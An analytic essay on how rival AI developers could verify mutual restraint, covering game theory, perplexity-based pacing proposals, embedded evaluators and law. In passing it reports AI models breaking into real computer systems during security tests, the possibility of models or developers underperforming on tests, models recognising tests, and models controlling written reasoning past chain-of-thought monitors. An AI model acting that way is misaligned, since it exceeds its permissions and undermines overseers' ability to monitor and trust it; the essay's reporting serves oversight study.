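It also weakens the threat. Suppose A is confident that B is honest. If A sees a warning sign, it should conclude that the sign is probably a mistake and that B, having seen no warning sign itself, will keep the pledge. A then does better by ignoring the sign than by starting a damaging fight. But if B expects A to reason this way, B can cheat without fearing retaliation.

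Researchers have found several ways around the problem. *Using Private and Public Assessments in Security Information Sharing Agreements* (2016) describes models in which firms report after each round what they have seen, and the reports serve as a public signal. Cooperation is also possible when the two sides' signals are similar enough. The economist Takuo Sugaya later proved that patient players can cooperate without communicating.

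Some solutions use strategies that let each player choose the best move without guessing what the other has seen. *Repeated Multimarket Contact with Private Monitoring* (2016) studies such strategies for two players who play several prisoner's dilemmas at once, as A and B would if they competed in several markets.

Exchanging reports is the most practical of these for A and B, but *Applications of Repeated Games in Wireless Networks* (2015) points out that players will lie about their signals if lying benefits them. B could hide evidence that its own partner had resold access, and A could invent evidence to justify a release it already wanted. An outside monitor that reported its findings to both companies at the same time would remove much of this difficulty.

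Keppo and colleagues tested how unequal information affects two competing software pricing agents, both running on an open DeepSeek model. The agents competed for up to 1,000 rounds, with ten runs per condition. When both could see each other's past prices, prices settled 22% above the competitive level. When one could see only its own results, they settled 7% above it. Companies might behave differently from agents with a one-page prompt, but the drop matches the theory that a player who cannot see breaches cannot credibly threaten to punish them.

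### How people play when mistakes happen

The theory shows which rules could sustain cooperation, but not which ones people use. In *Slow to Anger and Fast to Forgive*, Fudenberg, Rand and Dreber had 384 people play repeated prisoner's dilemmas at Harvard. A player who cooperated lost 2 points and the partner gained 3, 4, 5 or 8 points, depending on the session. After each round the game had a 7 in 8 chance of continuing, so games averaged about eight rounds.

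In the main sessions, the computer reversed one in eight of the players' choices. Players saw the move their partner ended up making but not the one the partner had intended, so a defection could have been deliberate or accidental.

When cooperation gave the partner only 3 points, always defecting was the only stable outcome, and people cooperated 32% of the time. With higher benefits, cooperation could be stable, and people cooperated between 49% and 61% of the time. These figures come from the last four games of each session, when players had some experience.

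The possibility of accidents made people more patient. With a benefit of 8 points, players kept cooperating after a partner's first defection 66% of the time, compared with 42% in sessions without errors. Fudenberg and colleagues call this leniency. Players were also more forgiving. After they had started to retaliate, they returned to cooperation 32% of the time, compared with 19% without errors.

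Fudenberg and colleagues then estimated which strategies people were using and simulated how well each would do against that mix. With a benefit of 8 points, retaliating once, and only after two defections in a row, earned 29.7 points a game. Permanent retaliation after the first defection earned 24.0, and always defecting earned 21.0. With a benefit of 3 points, the order reversed, and always defecting did best. Leniency is worthwhile when cooperation is valuable and enough other people are willing to cooperate.

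*Slow to Anger and Fast to Forgive*, an entry in FORRT's database of replication studies, lists one attempt to repeat the experiment, which succeeded in 2016.

A and B should be careful about copying the winning strategy. If A announced that it would retaliate only after two bad quarters in a row, B could cheat every other quarter and never trigger a response. Fudenberg and colleagues found that alternating in this way beats a population that uses this rule, although hardly any players in their experiment alternated. The experiment also did not test private evidence or very large temptations, because partners saw the same moves and players earned about $22 each.

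### How faster detection lowers a cheat's chance of winning

In all the games above, a cheat who is caught faces the consequences for many more rounds. Agreements about the most advanced AI may differ, because the winner of a race might never need the loser's cooperation again. Aarne and Petrie's model, built for agreements that special hardware would help verify, covers this case.

In the model, one state cheats secretly, the other eventually finds out, and both then race until one wins or disaster strikes. With mutual restraint again worth 1, winning worth W and a risk of disaster p, the agreement is stable when

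W × (1 − p) × q < 1,

where q is the chance that the state that cheated first wins. Aarne and Petrie argue that q depends heavily on how fast the other state detects the breach. With quick detection the race restarts almost level and q stays near 50%, whereas a long secret head start pushes it much higher.

If W = 2 and p = 20%, the agreement is stable when q is below 62.5%. Suppose, for illustration, that q starts at 50% and rises by three percentage points with each month of undetected cheating. If detection takes two months, q is 56% and cheating is worth 0.90, compared with 1 for restraint. If it takes six months, q is 68% and cheating is worth 1.09. The other state therefore has about four months to discover the breach.

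Fast detection cannot sustain every agreement. If W is 2.5 and p is 10%, cheating is worth 1.125 even when detection is instant and q is exactly 50%.

Aarne and Petrie accept that counting a loss as 0 makes racing look less attractive than it is. With W = 2, p = 20% and q = 60%, cheating is worth 0.96 and the agreement holds, but if losing is worth 0.2 instead of 0, cheating is worth 1.02 and the agreement fails.

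### Why a prize that ends the game undoes reciprocity

In the quarterly example of A and B, suppose B discovers every breach at once, but a quarter of cheating also gives A some chance of a final victory worth 100, after which B can no longer respond. With δ = 0.9 and T = 5, cheating is worthwhile for A once that chance exceeds 20%. If victory were certain, A would cheat for any prize worth more than about 28. Better detection cannot help here, because the punishment would come in later quarters, which is too late if A has already won.

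A known end date causes a similar problem. In the last quarter, neither company has any future cooperation to lose, so both cheat. Because both will cheat then anyway, neither has a reason to hold back in the quarter before, and the same reasoning applies to every earlier quarter. An experimental race game in *Humans Are More Diverse* (2026) avoids this by hiding the number of rounds. Each of two companies advances one step a round if it develops safely and one and a half steps if it does not, and the leader at the end wins a prize of 100.

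In that game, even the threat of mutual racing does not deter cheating if only the per-round payoffs count. According to *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment*, each company earns 2 a round if both are unsafe and only 1 if both are safe, before counting the risk that the winner loses everything. Carrying out a threat to race forever would therefore raise the other company's income per round.

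Gan (2026), in *Agreements Have a Clock*, calculates what monitoring can still achieve when a successful breakout is final. In Gan's scenario, two countries pause development of advanced AI, one six months behind the other. If the follower secretly resumes work, the leader has to find out before the follower catches up. Gan calls the time available the response window.

In the main example, mutual restraint is worth 2.5 to each country, a successful breakout 3.2 and a race 1. With these payoffs, a 32% chance of discovery within the window is enough to deter a breakout. A country that tried one anyway would succeed 68% of the time, and the leader would have no later rounds in which to punish it.

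The window also shrinks while both countries comply, because computing power keeps growing during the pause and a secret project that starts later moves faster. Gan puts the window at 12 months when the pause begins and 5.7 months after two years, by which time monitoring has to be about twice as intensive. In the example, after about 19 months the monitoring needed costs more than cooperation is worth. If the follower had as much computing power as the leader, the window would start at only 4.4 months, and at the same monitoring cost the agreement could not begin.

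For reciprocity to deter cheating, the leader must also be willing to carry out its threat to resume racing. In Gan's main example, a renewed race carries a 40% risk of catastrophe. In the more dangerous scenario used in the rest of the paper, the risk is 80%, and a leader that discovered a breakout at the start of the pause would rather stay paused than join the race. The follower would then have no retaliation to fear, however good the monitoring. The threat becomes believable only after about six months of safety research have made a race less deadly.

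These results depend on how permanent a victory would be. Gan assumes that a country loses its strategic position once its rival overtakes it during the pause. But in Gan's simulation, a leader that waits out a three-year pause still reaches the most advanced level of AI first, even though the follower overtakes it along the way. *The Tragedy of Productivity* (2025) adds that espionage, independent discovery or the spread of the technology could make even a decisive lead temporary. If the loser can recover, there are later rounds, and reciprocity can deter more cheating.

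Reciprocity has a better chance between A and B, since selling a hacking model to unvetted customers would bring extra revenue and market share but probably not permanent victory. The companies have little control over the payoffs or the weight they place on the future. They have more influence over the detection rate, because they can choose which acts to limit and pick those that leave traces the other company can find.

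## Choosing a limit that the other side can observe

A and B want to keep strong hacking models away from criminals. Neither can usefully promise that outright, because neither could tell whether the other had managed it. They have to promise something narrower, such as withholding certain weights, and the narrower promise should pass four tests:

- Both companies can define it the same way. "No dangerous models" fails, since each company would decide for itself what is dangerous. "No model that scores above 60 on ExploitBench with its safeguards off" comes much closer.
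- The other side can see whether a company is complying.
- A company cannot easily get round it by keeping to the wording while defeating the purpose.
- It reduces the risk that led to the agreement.

In *How should we define “capabilities activities” for the purpose of pacing?*, Westover and Sheffield (2026) set similar tests for a limit on the computing power that companies use to make AI more capable. The limit should slow progress substantially and still work when companies relabel their activities to escape it, and reasonable experts should mostly agree on what it covers. They had legislation or voluntary commitments in mind. In an agreement across borders, the limit must also be visible to the other side, because no regulator can check compliance on a foreign rival's behalf.

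### Six limits compared

In the table, "the risk" is that hackers get hold of strong models, unless the entry names another one.

| Limit | Same definition in both companies? | Can the other side see it? | Hard to get round? | Does it reduce the risk? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No public release of strong weights | Yes, once they agree on a test | Yes, within hours | Fairly hard, though users could improve a model released just below the limit | Yes, a great deal |
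| Customer vetting | Only with a written standard for each check | Partly | No; customers can resell or share access | Yes, for hosted and licensed models |
| Waiting period before use | Yes, if they agree on what counts as a new model | Release dates only, not when training ended | No; a developer can make many small updates | Somewhat; it gives time to find faults |
| Capability threshold | Yes, with the same test and settings | Only for models it can obtain | Partly; a developer can make a model underperform | Yes, if the test measures the right ability |
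| Cap on computing power | Mostly, but they may dispute which work counts | Large sites, but not what runs there | No; better algorithms do more with less | Only indirectly |
| Cap on the rate at which AI improves AI | No | No | No | Hardly; it is aimed at loss of control |

Each side can easily see whether the other is keeping a ban on publishing strong weights, but the ban would be a large sacrifice for B alone, since A publishes no weights. B would want a concession in return. The obvious one is vetting by A, which B can only partly check.

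B could try applying to A's partners for accounts under invented names. If the partners wrongly approve 5% of bad applicants, ten test applications a quarter give B a 40% chance of catching at least one wrong approval, well above the 11% detection rate that deterred cheating under the first set of quarterly payoffs. At a 1% error rate, the chance is just under 10%. The pledge would have to permit these applications, which would otherwise probably break the sellers' terms. A single wrong approval might be an honest mistake, and the method would not expose a favoured customer whom A had quietly let in.

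A cap on computing power looks more objective because both companies can count the arithmetic operations in a training run, but that count has become a poor guide to what a model can do. Most of the Claude models that Anthropic released in 2026 took fewer than 10²⁶ operations to train, including some that advanced the state of the art, according to Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish in *Anthropic 称今年多数 Claude 模型训练算力低于 10²⁶ FLOPs*, a report on the Chinese technology news site IT之家. McCandlish attributes much of the recent progress to better algorithms. Since June, Anthropic has recommended a regulatory threshold of 10²⁵ operations, which would catch more models for now, but further gains in efficiency would weaken it too.

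A cap could cover all the computing power that a company spends on improving AI, rather than limiting each training run. Westover and Sheffield point out that the simplest version would count all of the company's computing. This would leave little to dispute, but it would also limit safety research and customers' access to models. They prefer to exempt some of this work, and would rather count harmless work by mistake than miss work that speeds up AI.

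The rate at which AI improves AI is the hardest of the six to measure. Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* offers three figures to track: how much AI research is done by AI, how well people oversee AI agents, and how the company divides its computing power. All three depend on records that only the company holds.

METR, an independent organisation that tests AI models, had unusual access when it examined the question for its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). Anthropic blacked out most of the evidence in the report that METR had found most informative, saying it could help other developers. B is the kind of reader Anthropic wanted to exclude. Even with the full evidence, METR and Anthropic's own researchers were unsure how to interpret much of it. The tests are also becoming less useful.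 Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) report in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, another METR publication, that abilities relevant to AI research are getting harder to measure.

### What two arms treaties left out

The United States, the Soviet Union and Britain faced this choice when they negotiated over nuclear tests. An explosion in the atmosphere spreads radioactive debris that other countries can collect and analyse. An underground explosion mostly produces a tremor, and in the early 1960s seismologists could not reliably tell a small explosion from an earthquake. The Americans wanted seven inspections a year on Soviet soil, but the Soviets would accept no more than three.

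In the Partial Test Ban Treaty of 1963, the United States, the United Kingdom and the Soviet Union settled for banning the nuclear tests they could observe, which were those in the atmosphere, in outer space and under water. The treaty greatly reduced fallout, but it still allowed underground tests, and the United States and the Soviet Union used them to keep developing weapons for more than 25 years.

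The first Strategic Arms Limitation Talks (SALT) between the United States and the Soviet Union ended in 1972 with a five-year cap on missile launchers. Satellites could photograph silos, and each side promised not to interfere with the other's satellites or deliberately hide launchers from them. But a photograph of a closed silo does not show how many warheads its missile carries, and the agreement did not limit warheads. Over the following decade both countries added thousands of warheads, mainly by putting several on one missile.

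The second agreement, signed in 1979, included a partial remedy. Each side could observe the other's missile tests, so the two sides agreed that if either had tested a type of missile with several warheads, every missile of that type would count as carrying several. The US Senate never ratified the agreement, but its counting rule would be useful to A and B.

If A sold one underlying model as two products, as Anthropic does with Mythos 5.2 and Fable 5.2, a rule modelled on the missile one would give both products the score the model gets with its safeguards off. B would no longer have to judge how well A's safeguards worked. But A would have to stop general sales of its main product, so it would probably accept the rule only if the threshold were high.

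### How perplexity measures a model

The main proposals of November and December 2026 concern a different danger, that AI will help build its own successors faster than people can check them. They are part of the debate on pacing, or deliberately limiting how fast AI capabilities advance without stopping development. In *Perplexity and Intelligence*, published by OpenAI on 22 November, its chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, proposed that developers agree on limits based on "perplexity and other measurements". Developers would not cross the first limit until they had reached a specific milestone in understanding and monitoring AI behaviour.

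Perplexity describes how well a model predicts text. In pretraining, the first stage of training, a model reads a huge amount of text and learns to predict the next token, a word or part of one. To test it, the developer gives it text that it has not trained on and records the probability it assigned to each token that actually came next. For N tokens with probabilities p₁ to p_N,

log-perplexity = −(ln p₁ + ln p₂ + … + ln p_N) / N

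and perplexity is e raised to that power. Lower is better. Researchers also call log-perplexity the cross-entropy loss, or pretraining loss.

Take the sentence "The server went down", with each word as one token and invented probabilities:

| Token | Probability the model gave it | −ln p |
|---|---|---|
| The | 1/4 | 1.39 |
| server | 1/8 | 2.08 |
| went | 1/4 | 1.39 |
| down | 1/2 | 0.69 |

The last column adds up to 5.55. Dividing by four gives a log-perplexity of 1.39 and a perplexity of 4. On average, the model was as unsure as if it had been choosing among four equally likely words.

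OpenAI puts GPT-3.5, the basis of the original ChatGPT, at a log-perplexity of about 0.99 and GPT-4 at about 0.91. A model at about 0.76 began to produce groundbreaking results in mathematics. If the logarithms are natural, these are perplexities of about 2.7, 2.5 and 2.1. Pachocki expects further transformative abilities between 0.70 and 0.68, but does not know what they will be. Exame's *Cientista-chefe da OpenAI propõe limite até IA ser mais segura* (2026) stresses that this range is an extrapolation, not the ceiling he wants the industry to adopt.

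### Why two companies' figures are hard to compare

Suppose a second company's software splits "server" into "serv" and "er". Its model gives "serv" a probability of 1/8 and then gives "er" a probability of 1, so it predicts the sentence as well as the first model. But the same total of 5.55 is now averaged over five tokens, so log-perplexity falls to 1.11 and perplexity to about 3. If the limit prohibited log-perplexity below 1.2, the second company would violate it and the first would not.

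Dividing by the length of the text in bytes instead of the number of tokens solves this. The sentence is 20 bytes long, counting spaces. Both models gave it a probability of 1 in 256, which is 8 bits, so both score 0.4 bits per byte.

Different test sets are harder to deal with. Hindustan Times' *OpenAI reveals internal pretraining metrics, wants an AI speed limit* says that OpenAI measured its models on a fixed snapshot of the company's own code. Computer code repeats itself more than most prose, so a model usually scores lower on code. A model that B had trained largely on Chinese text might also look weaker on American code than it was. Outsiders also cannot repeat the test, and InfoCom's *Η OpenAI προτείνει όρια και δικλίδες ασφαλείας για την υπερνοημοσύνη* (2026), a Greek report that draws on TechCrunch, notes that they have no way to verify OpenAI's figures.

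Microsoft has made one direct comparison with OpenAI. *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, by the blogger thezvi, quotes Microsoft's Mustafa Suleyman, who reported a log-perplexity of 0.819 for MAI-2 Base, close to the base model of GPT-5.6 Sol. OpenAI let Microsoft use its test set, and both companies split text the same way. Suleyman called this access a special case and suggested bits per byte for wider use. OpenAI is unlikely to give its private code to a Chinese competitor, so A and B would need a neutral set of texts and would have to negotiate how much of each language to include.

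### What OpenAI proposes and concedes

Pachocki's main argument for perplexity is that it remains a useful measure as models improve. GPT-4 largely mastered the benchmarks used to test GPT-2 and GPT-3, so a threshold on any one benchmark soon loses its meaning. Perplexity also registers progress whether people or AI systems made it, which matters to Pachocki because he thinks AI could produce a rapid series of advances in pretraining as soon as 2027. Unlike a cap on computing power, a perplexity limit also accounts for better algorithms.

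He concedes four weaknesses. Developers use different data, so their figures are hard to compare. Perplexity does not correspond to any task people care about. It misses gains after pretraining, most notably from chain-of-thought reasoning, in which a model writes out intermediate steps before it answers. And nobody knows the lowest loss a model could reach, because text is partly unpredictable.

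It is hard to decide where to set a limit because the floor, the lowest possible log-perplexity, is unknown. Moving from 0.76 to 0.68 would close half of the remaining distance if the floor were 0.60, but only about a sixth if it were 0.30. Pachocki expects small improvements near the floor to bring larger leaps in ability, so a step that looks modest on the scale could be dangerous.

The milestone is also vague. Pachocki's example is a successor to chain-of-thought monitors, which read a model's written reasoning for signs of misconduct. IBTimes Australia's *OpenAI Chief Scientist Proposes Industry AI Limits Tied to Perplexity Intelligence Metric* (2026) cites a Reuters report that the proposal does not specify the milestone, how to measure it or who would verify it.

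Sam Altman and Greg Brockman, OpenAI's chief executive and president, took the idea further on 30 November in OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future*. They want limits on how far superintelligence may exceed human ability, which society could relax as safety techniques and human capabilities improve. A developer would have to demonstrate sufficient safeguards at each capability threshold before going further. For the first threshold, they would focus on whether people can still monitor the models. They give no figure for any threshold, and Altman called the proposal a high-level idea whose details "will matter a lot" in a post quoted in NDTV Profit's *Sam Altman Raises AI Superintelligence Control Question* (2026).

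### Kaplan's objections

On 4 December Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, replied with Anthropic's own loss curve and offered to work on shared measures. In *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, Kaplan (2026) calls loss an excellent research tool but sees three drawbacks to using it as a limit.

It misses most of what happens after pretraining, when developers use reinforcement learning, in which the model practises tasks such as coding and gets rewards for good results. IT之家's *Anthropic 回应 OpenAI“AI 限速”倡议* lists the figures Kaplan used. The capability scores come from Anthropic's internal version of the Epoch index.

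| OpenAI model | Pretraining loss | Capability score |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | about 0.904 | 127 |
| o1 | about 0.904 | 142.5 |
| o3 | 0.902 | 149 |
| GPT-4.5 | 0.876 | 137 |

A loss limit of 0.89 would have stopped GPT-4.5 but allowed o3, which was more capable. Similarly, Claude 3.5, 3.6 and 3.7 Sonnet had almost the same loss, but their capability scores rose from 130 to 133 to 140. thezvi draws a similar conclusion from OpenAI's chart, in which pretraining barely improved between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, almost three years later.

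Kaplan's second objection is that developers could cheat, because a limit would make them want their models to test badly instead of well. *Anthropic回应AI限速设想* (2026), from another Chinese news site, 凤凰网, summarises his point that a developer could adjust its training so that the loss figure got worse while the model stayed just as capable, at almost no cost. For instance, it might finish pretraining on text quite unlike the test set and restore the lost skill later.

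The third objection is that a limit on pretraining alone would push companies towards more reinforcement learning, which Kaplan considers riskier. Anthropic has thousands of practice environments for its models, and 凤凰网 reports that the company has evidence that faulty ones contributed to some recent incidents. Its automated misalignment scores, on which lower is better, also fall as the pretrained model gets larger, from 3.19 for Haiku 5.5 to 2.67 for Fable 5.2. These scores are weaker evidence, because the four products compared differ in ways other than pretraining and because, as IT之家 reports, Kaplan cautions that models increasingly recognise when someone is testing them.

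The two companies' positions are closer than the exchange suggests. Pachocki had already admitted that perplexity misses gains from later training, and he asked for other measurements alongside it. Kaplan would combine loss with the finished model's overall ability, its skill at evading monitors and how much AI speeds up research, and would add a waiting period and embedded evaluators (outside assessors who work inside the company). They disagree about where dangerous abilities come from. Pachocki thinks pretraining creates them and later training draws them out. If so, a limit on loss also limits what later training can achieve. But o3 gained 22 points over GPT-4o with almost no change in loss, so such a limit would still allow large gains in ability.

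Monitorability, OpenAI's proposed condition for going further, is no easier to measure. Kaplan accepts that a stronger pretrained model can do more of its reasoning without writing it down. He also notes that Claude Mythos 5.1 is better than earlier models at controlling its written reasoning when asked to. He still expects stronger monitors to help catch specific misconduct, such as escaping from a test environment.

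### Delays that companies imposed on themselves

Both companies had also slowed down without an agreement. OpenAI paused training and evaluation of its most capable models in September, and says this put it at a real competitive disadvantage. It complains that it makes such decisions without knowing whether other developers follow comparable standards. Exame cites a Wall Street Journal report that OpenAI also decided not to launch the successor to its Astra model that month, after the new model did worse in safety tests.

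On 30 November, Anthropic announced that it had moved the start of pretraining for its next leading model from November to January, a delay of at least six weeks. Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, rejects stopping AI development but argues for slowing it enough to do it safely, and describes Anthropic's steps as voluntary and unilateral. Mathur reports in *Anthropic pushes next AI model to January* that the company is moving more than 100 additional employees to safety and security work, and that Amodei puts the gap between American and Chinese models at six to 12 months. A six-week delay would use up 12% to 23% of that gap if Chinese developers did not slow down.

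Sambad English's *Anthropic postpones next AI model release to focus on safety work* reports that smaller research projects continue during the delay, and that Amodei will extend it if the safety work has not gone far enough by January. Anthropic has also postponed the general release of some advanced models and restricted internal use of one while testing it.

According to the same report, Anthropic will try out a waiting period. When a newly trained model advances the company's capabilities, staff will wait 14 days before using it to help develop more powerful successors. Amodei proposes that a legally required wait start at 60 to 90 days. If each model has to wait before it helps build the next, a 14-day wait allows at most 26 steps a year, and a wait of 60 to 90 days allows at most four to six. The idea is attractive because this limit holds however fast AI research becomes. But someone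 has to decide which models count as an advance, and a company could split one large improvement into several that do not qualify.

### What a foreign rival could check today

B could reliably check only what A releases. It can see whether A has published weights, and it can test any model that is openly sold, much as CAISI tested GLM-5.2. It can also partly check how A vets applicants by submitting test applications.

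B could not check whether A had delayed training. It would notice that no new model had appeared, but it could not tell whether A was holding back or struggling. It also could not tell when A had finished a model or whether A's researchers had waited 14 days to use it. B could read A's announcements, and if A's shares traded on an American exchange, securities law would give B some reason to believe them. thezvi points out that this law lets investors challenge a company's published figures, though he also thinks it discourages companies from publishing them.

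A perplexity limit would be easier for A to check than for B. If B published the weights of a base model (a model after pretraining and before any further training), A could calculate its perplexity on any text. B could not do the same with A's hosted models, which normally return answers but not the probability of every token in text the customer supplies. B would therefore have to trust A's account of its own compliance, unless A gave an independent tester the access needed to run the test.

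## Letting outside evaluators see what a developer does

B can test the models A sells, but it relies on what A publishes and on people who have worked inside A to learn about A's unreleased models or internal rules. Those people can inform B in five ways.

| Source | What it reveals | Who sees it | How soon |
|---|---|---|---|
| Risk report | The company's own account of its models, safeguards and internal use | Anyone, after redactions | About a month after the period it covers, in one recent case |
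| Independent audit | Whether outsiders accept that account | The auditor, then the public | Two to three months after the risk report |
| Incident report | A particular failure and its cause | A regulator, and the public if the company publishes it | Days for a regulator, often months for the public |
| Whistleblower | What the company would rather hide | A regulator or the press | Unpredictable |
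| Embedded evaluator | Daily practice, including internal use | The evaluator, then the public in part | At once for the evaluator, months for the public |

### What companies report about themselves

In a risk report, a developer argues that its models are safe enough. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (August 2026) covers unreleased models and describes how the company monitors internal use. The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* notes that the report disclosed Model 2, an internal model that Anthropic has no plans to release. Testing Anthropic's products would not have revealed this model.

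The same report disclosed that filters meant to stop models helping with biological weapons had not run on 133 million chats with contractors. The gap began in May 2025 and lasted 11 months, and the public learned of it 15 months, or five quarters, after it began. Reciprocity could still deter a breach that took that long to surface under the first set of quarterly payoffs for A and B, but not with the larger temptation of 12.

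An honest company can also publish an incomplete account of its own incidents, and an outsider's request for data can lead to a correction. On 30 July 2026 Anthropic disclosed three incidents in which its Claude models broke into real computer systems during security tests. The models had been told they had no internet access, but a configuration error had left them connected. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) explains that staff first searched about 141,000 transcripts. In August, while collecting transcripts that METR had requested, they found a batch the search had missed, which contained a fourth incident, from January. They then widened the search to 481 million transcripts and found nothing else as serious.

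Companies that sell shares also have to disclose risks to investors. IBTimes UK's *Anthropic Warns Its Own AI Could Undermine Safety Research* reports that Anthropic acknowledged in its October share-sale filing that its monitoring does not cover every internal and external use of its models. B can read that disclosure but cannot learn from it which uses go unmonitored.

### How far METR could confirm Anthropic's claims

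An audit tests the company's account against evidence. Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues (2026) warn that outside evaluators often get limited access to models, little information and not enough time. MINT Research's *Frontier AI Oversight and Governance* (2026) describes a framework with four levels of assurance, ranging from a short audit to continuous checks designed to withstand deception. The framework comes from AVERI, an auditing institute founded by Miles Brundage, OpenAI's former head of policy research. An agreement between rivals would need assurance near the highest level.

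METR's reviews of Anthropic show what outside evaluators can achieve with different amounts of access. In May, METR (2026) agreed with Anthropic that the company's February models posed little risk of causing a catastrophe by automating research, but found the evidence in Anthropic's report inadequate.

In October, METR reviewed Anthropic's claim that its models were unlikely to cause a catastrophe through misalignment, meaning by pursuing aims Anthropic did not intend. Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026), in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, worked only from Anthropic's internal version of the August report. Their best guess was that the risk was low, mainly because the models were not capable enough rather than because of Anthropic's safeguards or training. They called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment"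 and doubted that its methods would detect a higher risk if there were one.

METR's reviewers also saw examples missing from the public version, which led them to think that Anthropic's monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested, though they still accepted the company's conclusion. Anthropic had the right to veto the review but did not redact anything. A reader in China would still have to trust METR's account of the private examples.

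For a separate review in November, METR had the private report and extensive other data. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR again rated the risk of catastrophe as low, but found it plausible that Anthropic's July models had crossed the company's own early-warning threshold. In *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, thezvi summarises METR's estimate that capabilities were advancing about twice as fast as between March 2024 and October 2025, with a range of 1.3 to 3 times. METR could challenge Anthropic on a specific threshold because it had data as well as the company's argument.

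One evaluator can also examine several rivals. Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI each gave METR access to their most capable internal models, including the models' unedited written reasoning, for its *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)*. METR could publish private facts only with the companies' approval, and it did not design the exercise to hold them firmly to account. All four companies are American, so the exercise did not test whether a Chinese company would accept the same evaluator.

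### What Anthropic promised and delivered

On 12 September 2026 Amodei promised that Anthropic would give outside evaluators ongoing access like an employee's. The Indian Express reported that the evaluators would have desks, badges and company laptops, with permissions mostly comparable to those of internal risk teams. They would check whether the company followed its stated safety practices. Amodei made the commitment unilaterally, and Altman said OpenAI would do the same, according to ABC News' *AI rivals found rare agreement on safety* (2026).

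Six days later Anthropic named its first embedded evaluator, Faculty, the specialist AI business of consulting firm Accenture. Anthropic's *Partnering with Accenture on embedded evaluation* (2026) conceded that no standards yet existed for what evaluators should see or how they should report it. Anthropic pays for the work, although Stanciuc's *Anthropic is funding its own independent evaluator* (2026) reports that the company thinks pooled or government funding would be better. Anthropic and Accenture already ran a joint business group, which Tom's Guide's *OpenAI and Anthropic have a plan to stop AI from going rogue* contrasts with an open letter in which evaluators opposed other significant business ties with the companies they assess.

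Publication rights were harder to settle. According to Reuters' *Behind AI industry's call for independent reviews*, people familiar with the talks said that as of 5 October, Anthropic and OpenAI were still seeking strict control over evaluators' reports. Anthropic said this did not accurately describe all its discussions, and OpenAI denied seeking the right to approve the reports' full text.

Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026), dated 15 October, announced that a METR team had begun work with employee-like access. Infobae's *Anthropic concede a una ONG acceso de empleado* (2026) gives the terms. Six METR staff received laptops, office space and tools equivalent to those of Anthropic's own risk teams. Anthropic cannot veto their reports, but it can require redactions in narrow categories agreed in advance. METR can publicly dispute a redaction without revealing what it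 covers. Other evaluators get less access, and those on the lowest tier need Anthropic's approval to publish.

METR has less access than an employee does to customer data, legally privileged material and model architecture. Clubic's *Six évaluateurs indépendants s'installent chez Anthropic* reports that Anthropic fears leaks of its architecture because evaluators may also work for other companies, but that Anthropic may share some details when the need is strong enough. For A and B, the most serious gap would be customer data, because an evaluator who cannot see who the customers are cannot check whether A vetted them.

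### What OpenAI offered

OpenAI signed agreements with four organisations on 16 November. thezvi, in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, sets out their tasks and terms:

| Assessor | Task | Main limits |
|---|---|---|
| Apollo Research | Whether models could secretly work against OpenAI, and whether safeguards would notice | Six people for four months; to publish what employees say, they need OpenAI's formal confirmation or independent evidence |
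| METR | Misaligned behaviour in OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run | A second, broader assessment awaits agreement on its scope |
| Transluce | The quality and coverage of OpenAI's alignment tests | Six weeks at first; no public results about internal-only models |
| Goodfire | What happens inside models during training | Mainly serves OpenAI's own researchers |

This fell well short of what Altman had promised. Sydney Von Arx, founder of the safety research group Nightingale, told NPR that none of the assessors could read OpenAI's internal Slack messages and that only two of the four organisations seemed free to talk to employees. Boise State Public Radio's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) adds that Apollo must involve OpenAI before talking substantively with staff the company has not approved in advance. OpenAI replied that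 assessors can ask to speak to other employees and that it expects to deepen the relationships over time.

thezvi points out that none of the four assessments checks whether OpenAI keeps its own safety commitments. They could still uncover serious faults in its models. But a rival considering mutual restraint would care most about whether the company does what it has promised, and the assessors have no mandate to answer that.

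Earlier work at OpenAI shows why short visits are a poor substitute for permanent access. Reuters reports that the safety organisations METR and Redwood Research planned to spend two days there investigating the Hugging Face break-in, but needed six days over three visits. They received a more complete set of transcripts only on the last visit, after pointing out gaps. They stood by their findings and praised the access they eventually got, but said that fear of deterring other companies from inviting evaluators had influenced how they wrote and redacted the report.

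### When employees speak up

Employees can tell an evaluator where to look, if they feel safe doing so. In October OpenAI fired three safety researchers for what it called violations of its rules on sensitive information. Two of them, Mikita Balesni and Tomek Korbak, believed OpenAI fired them because of how they communicated with outside evaluators. In CNBC's *AIs quiet safety gatekeepers are stepping into the spotlight* (2026), Balesni says former colleagues were afraid to speak. OpenAI disputed that account.

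Other employees speak publicly after they leave. thezvi's *The Safety Culture at the Labs is Broken* recounts that David Robinson, who led the writing of OpenAI's safety reports, resigned and warned that AI companies were not being nearly careful enough. Such a warning might make B trust A less, but B could not learn from it whether A had broken a particular promise.

California's SB 53 protects employees who work on serious AI risks when they report a catastrophic danger or a breach of the act to state or federal authorities. It also requires large developers to run an anonymous internal reporting channel. It does not protect an employee of A who contacts B, and an employee of B who contacted A could face prosecution under China's secrecy laws.

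### What the law makes visible abroad

Four sets of rules matter most here. They give governments more information than they give foreign companies.

| Rules | State in December 2026 | Information on internal use | What foreigners can read |
|---|---|---|---|
| California's SB 53 | In force since January 2026 | Risk summaries go to a state office, normally every three months | Safety frameworks and reports on new models, with redactions |
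| New York's RAISE Act | Signed in December 2025, takes effect in January 2027 | Closely follows SB 53 | Safety frameworks, with redactions |
| EU code of practice for general-purpose AI | Voluntary, but helps companies comply with the AI Act, which the EU has been able to enforce on these models since August 2026 | Little about models that never reach the EU market | Summaries of some safety documents |
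| China's generative AI measures | In force since August 2023 | None | A list of registered services |

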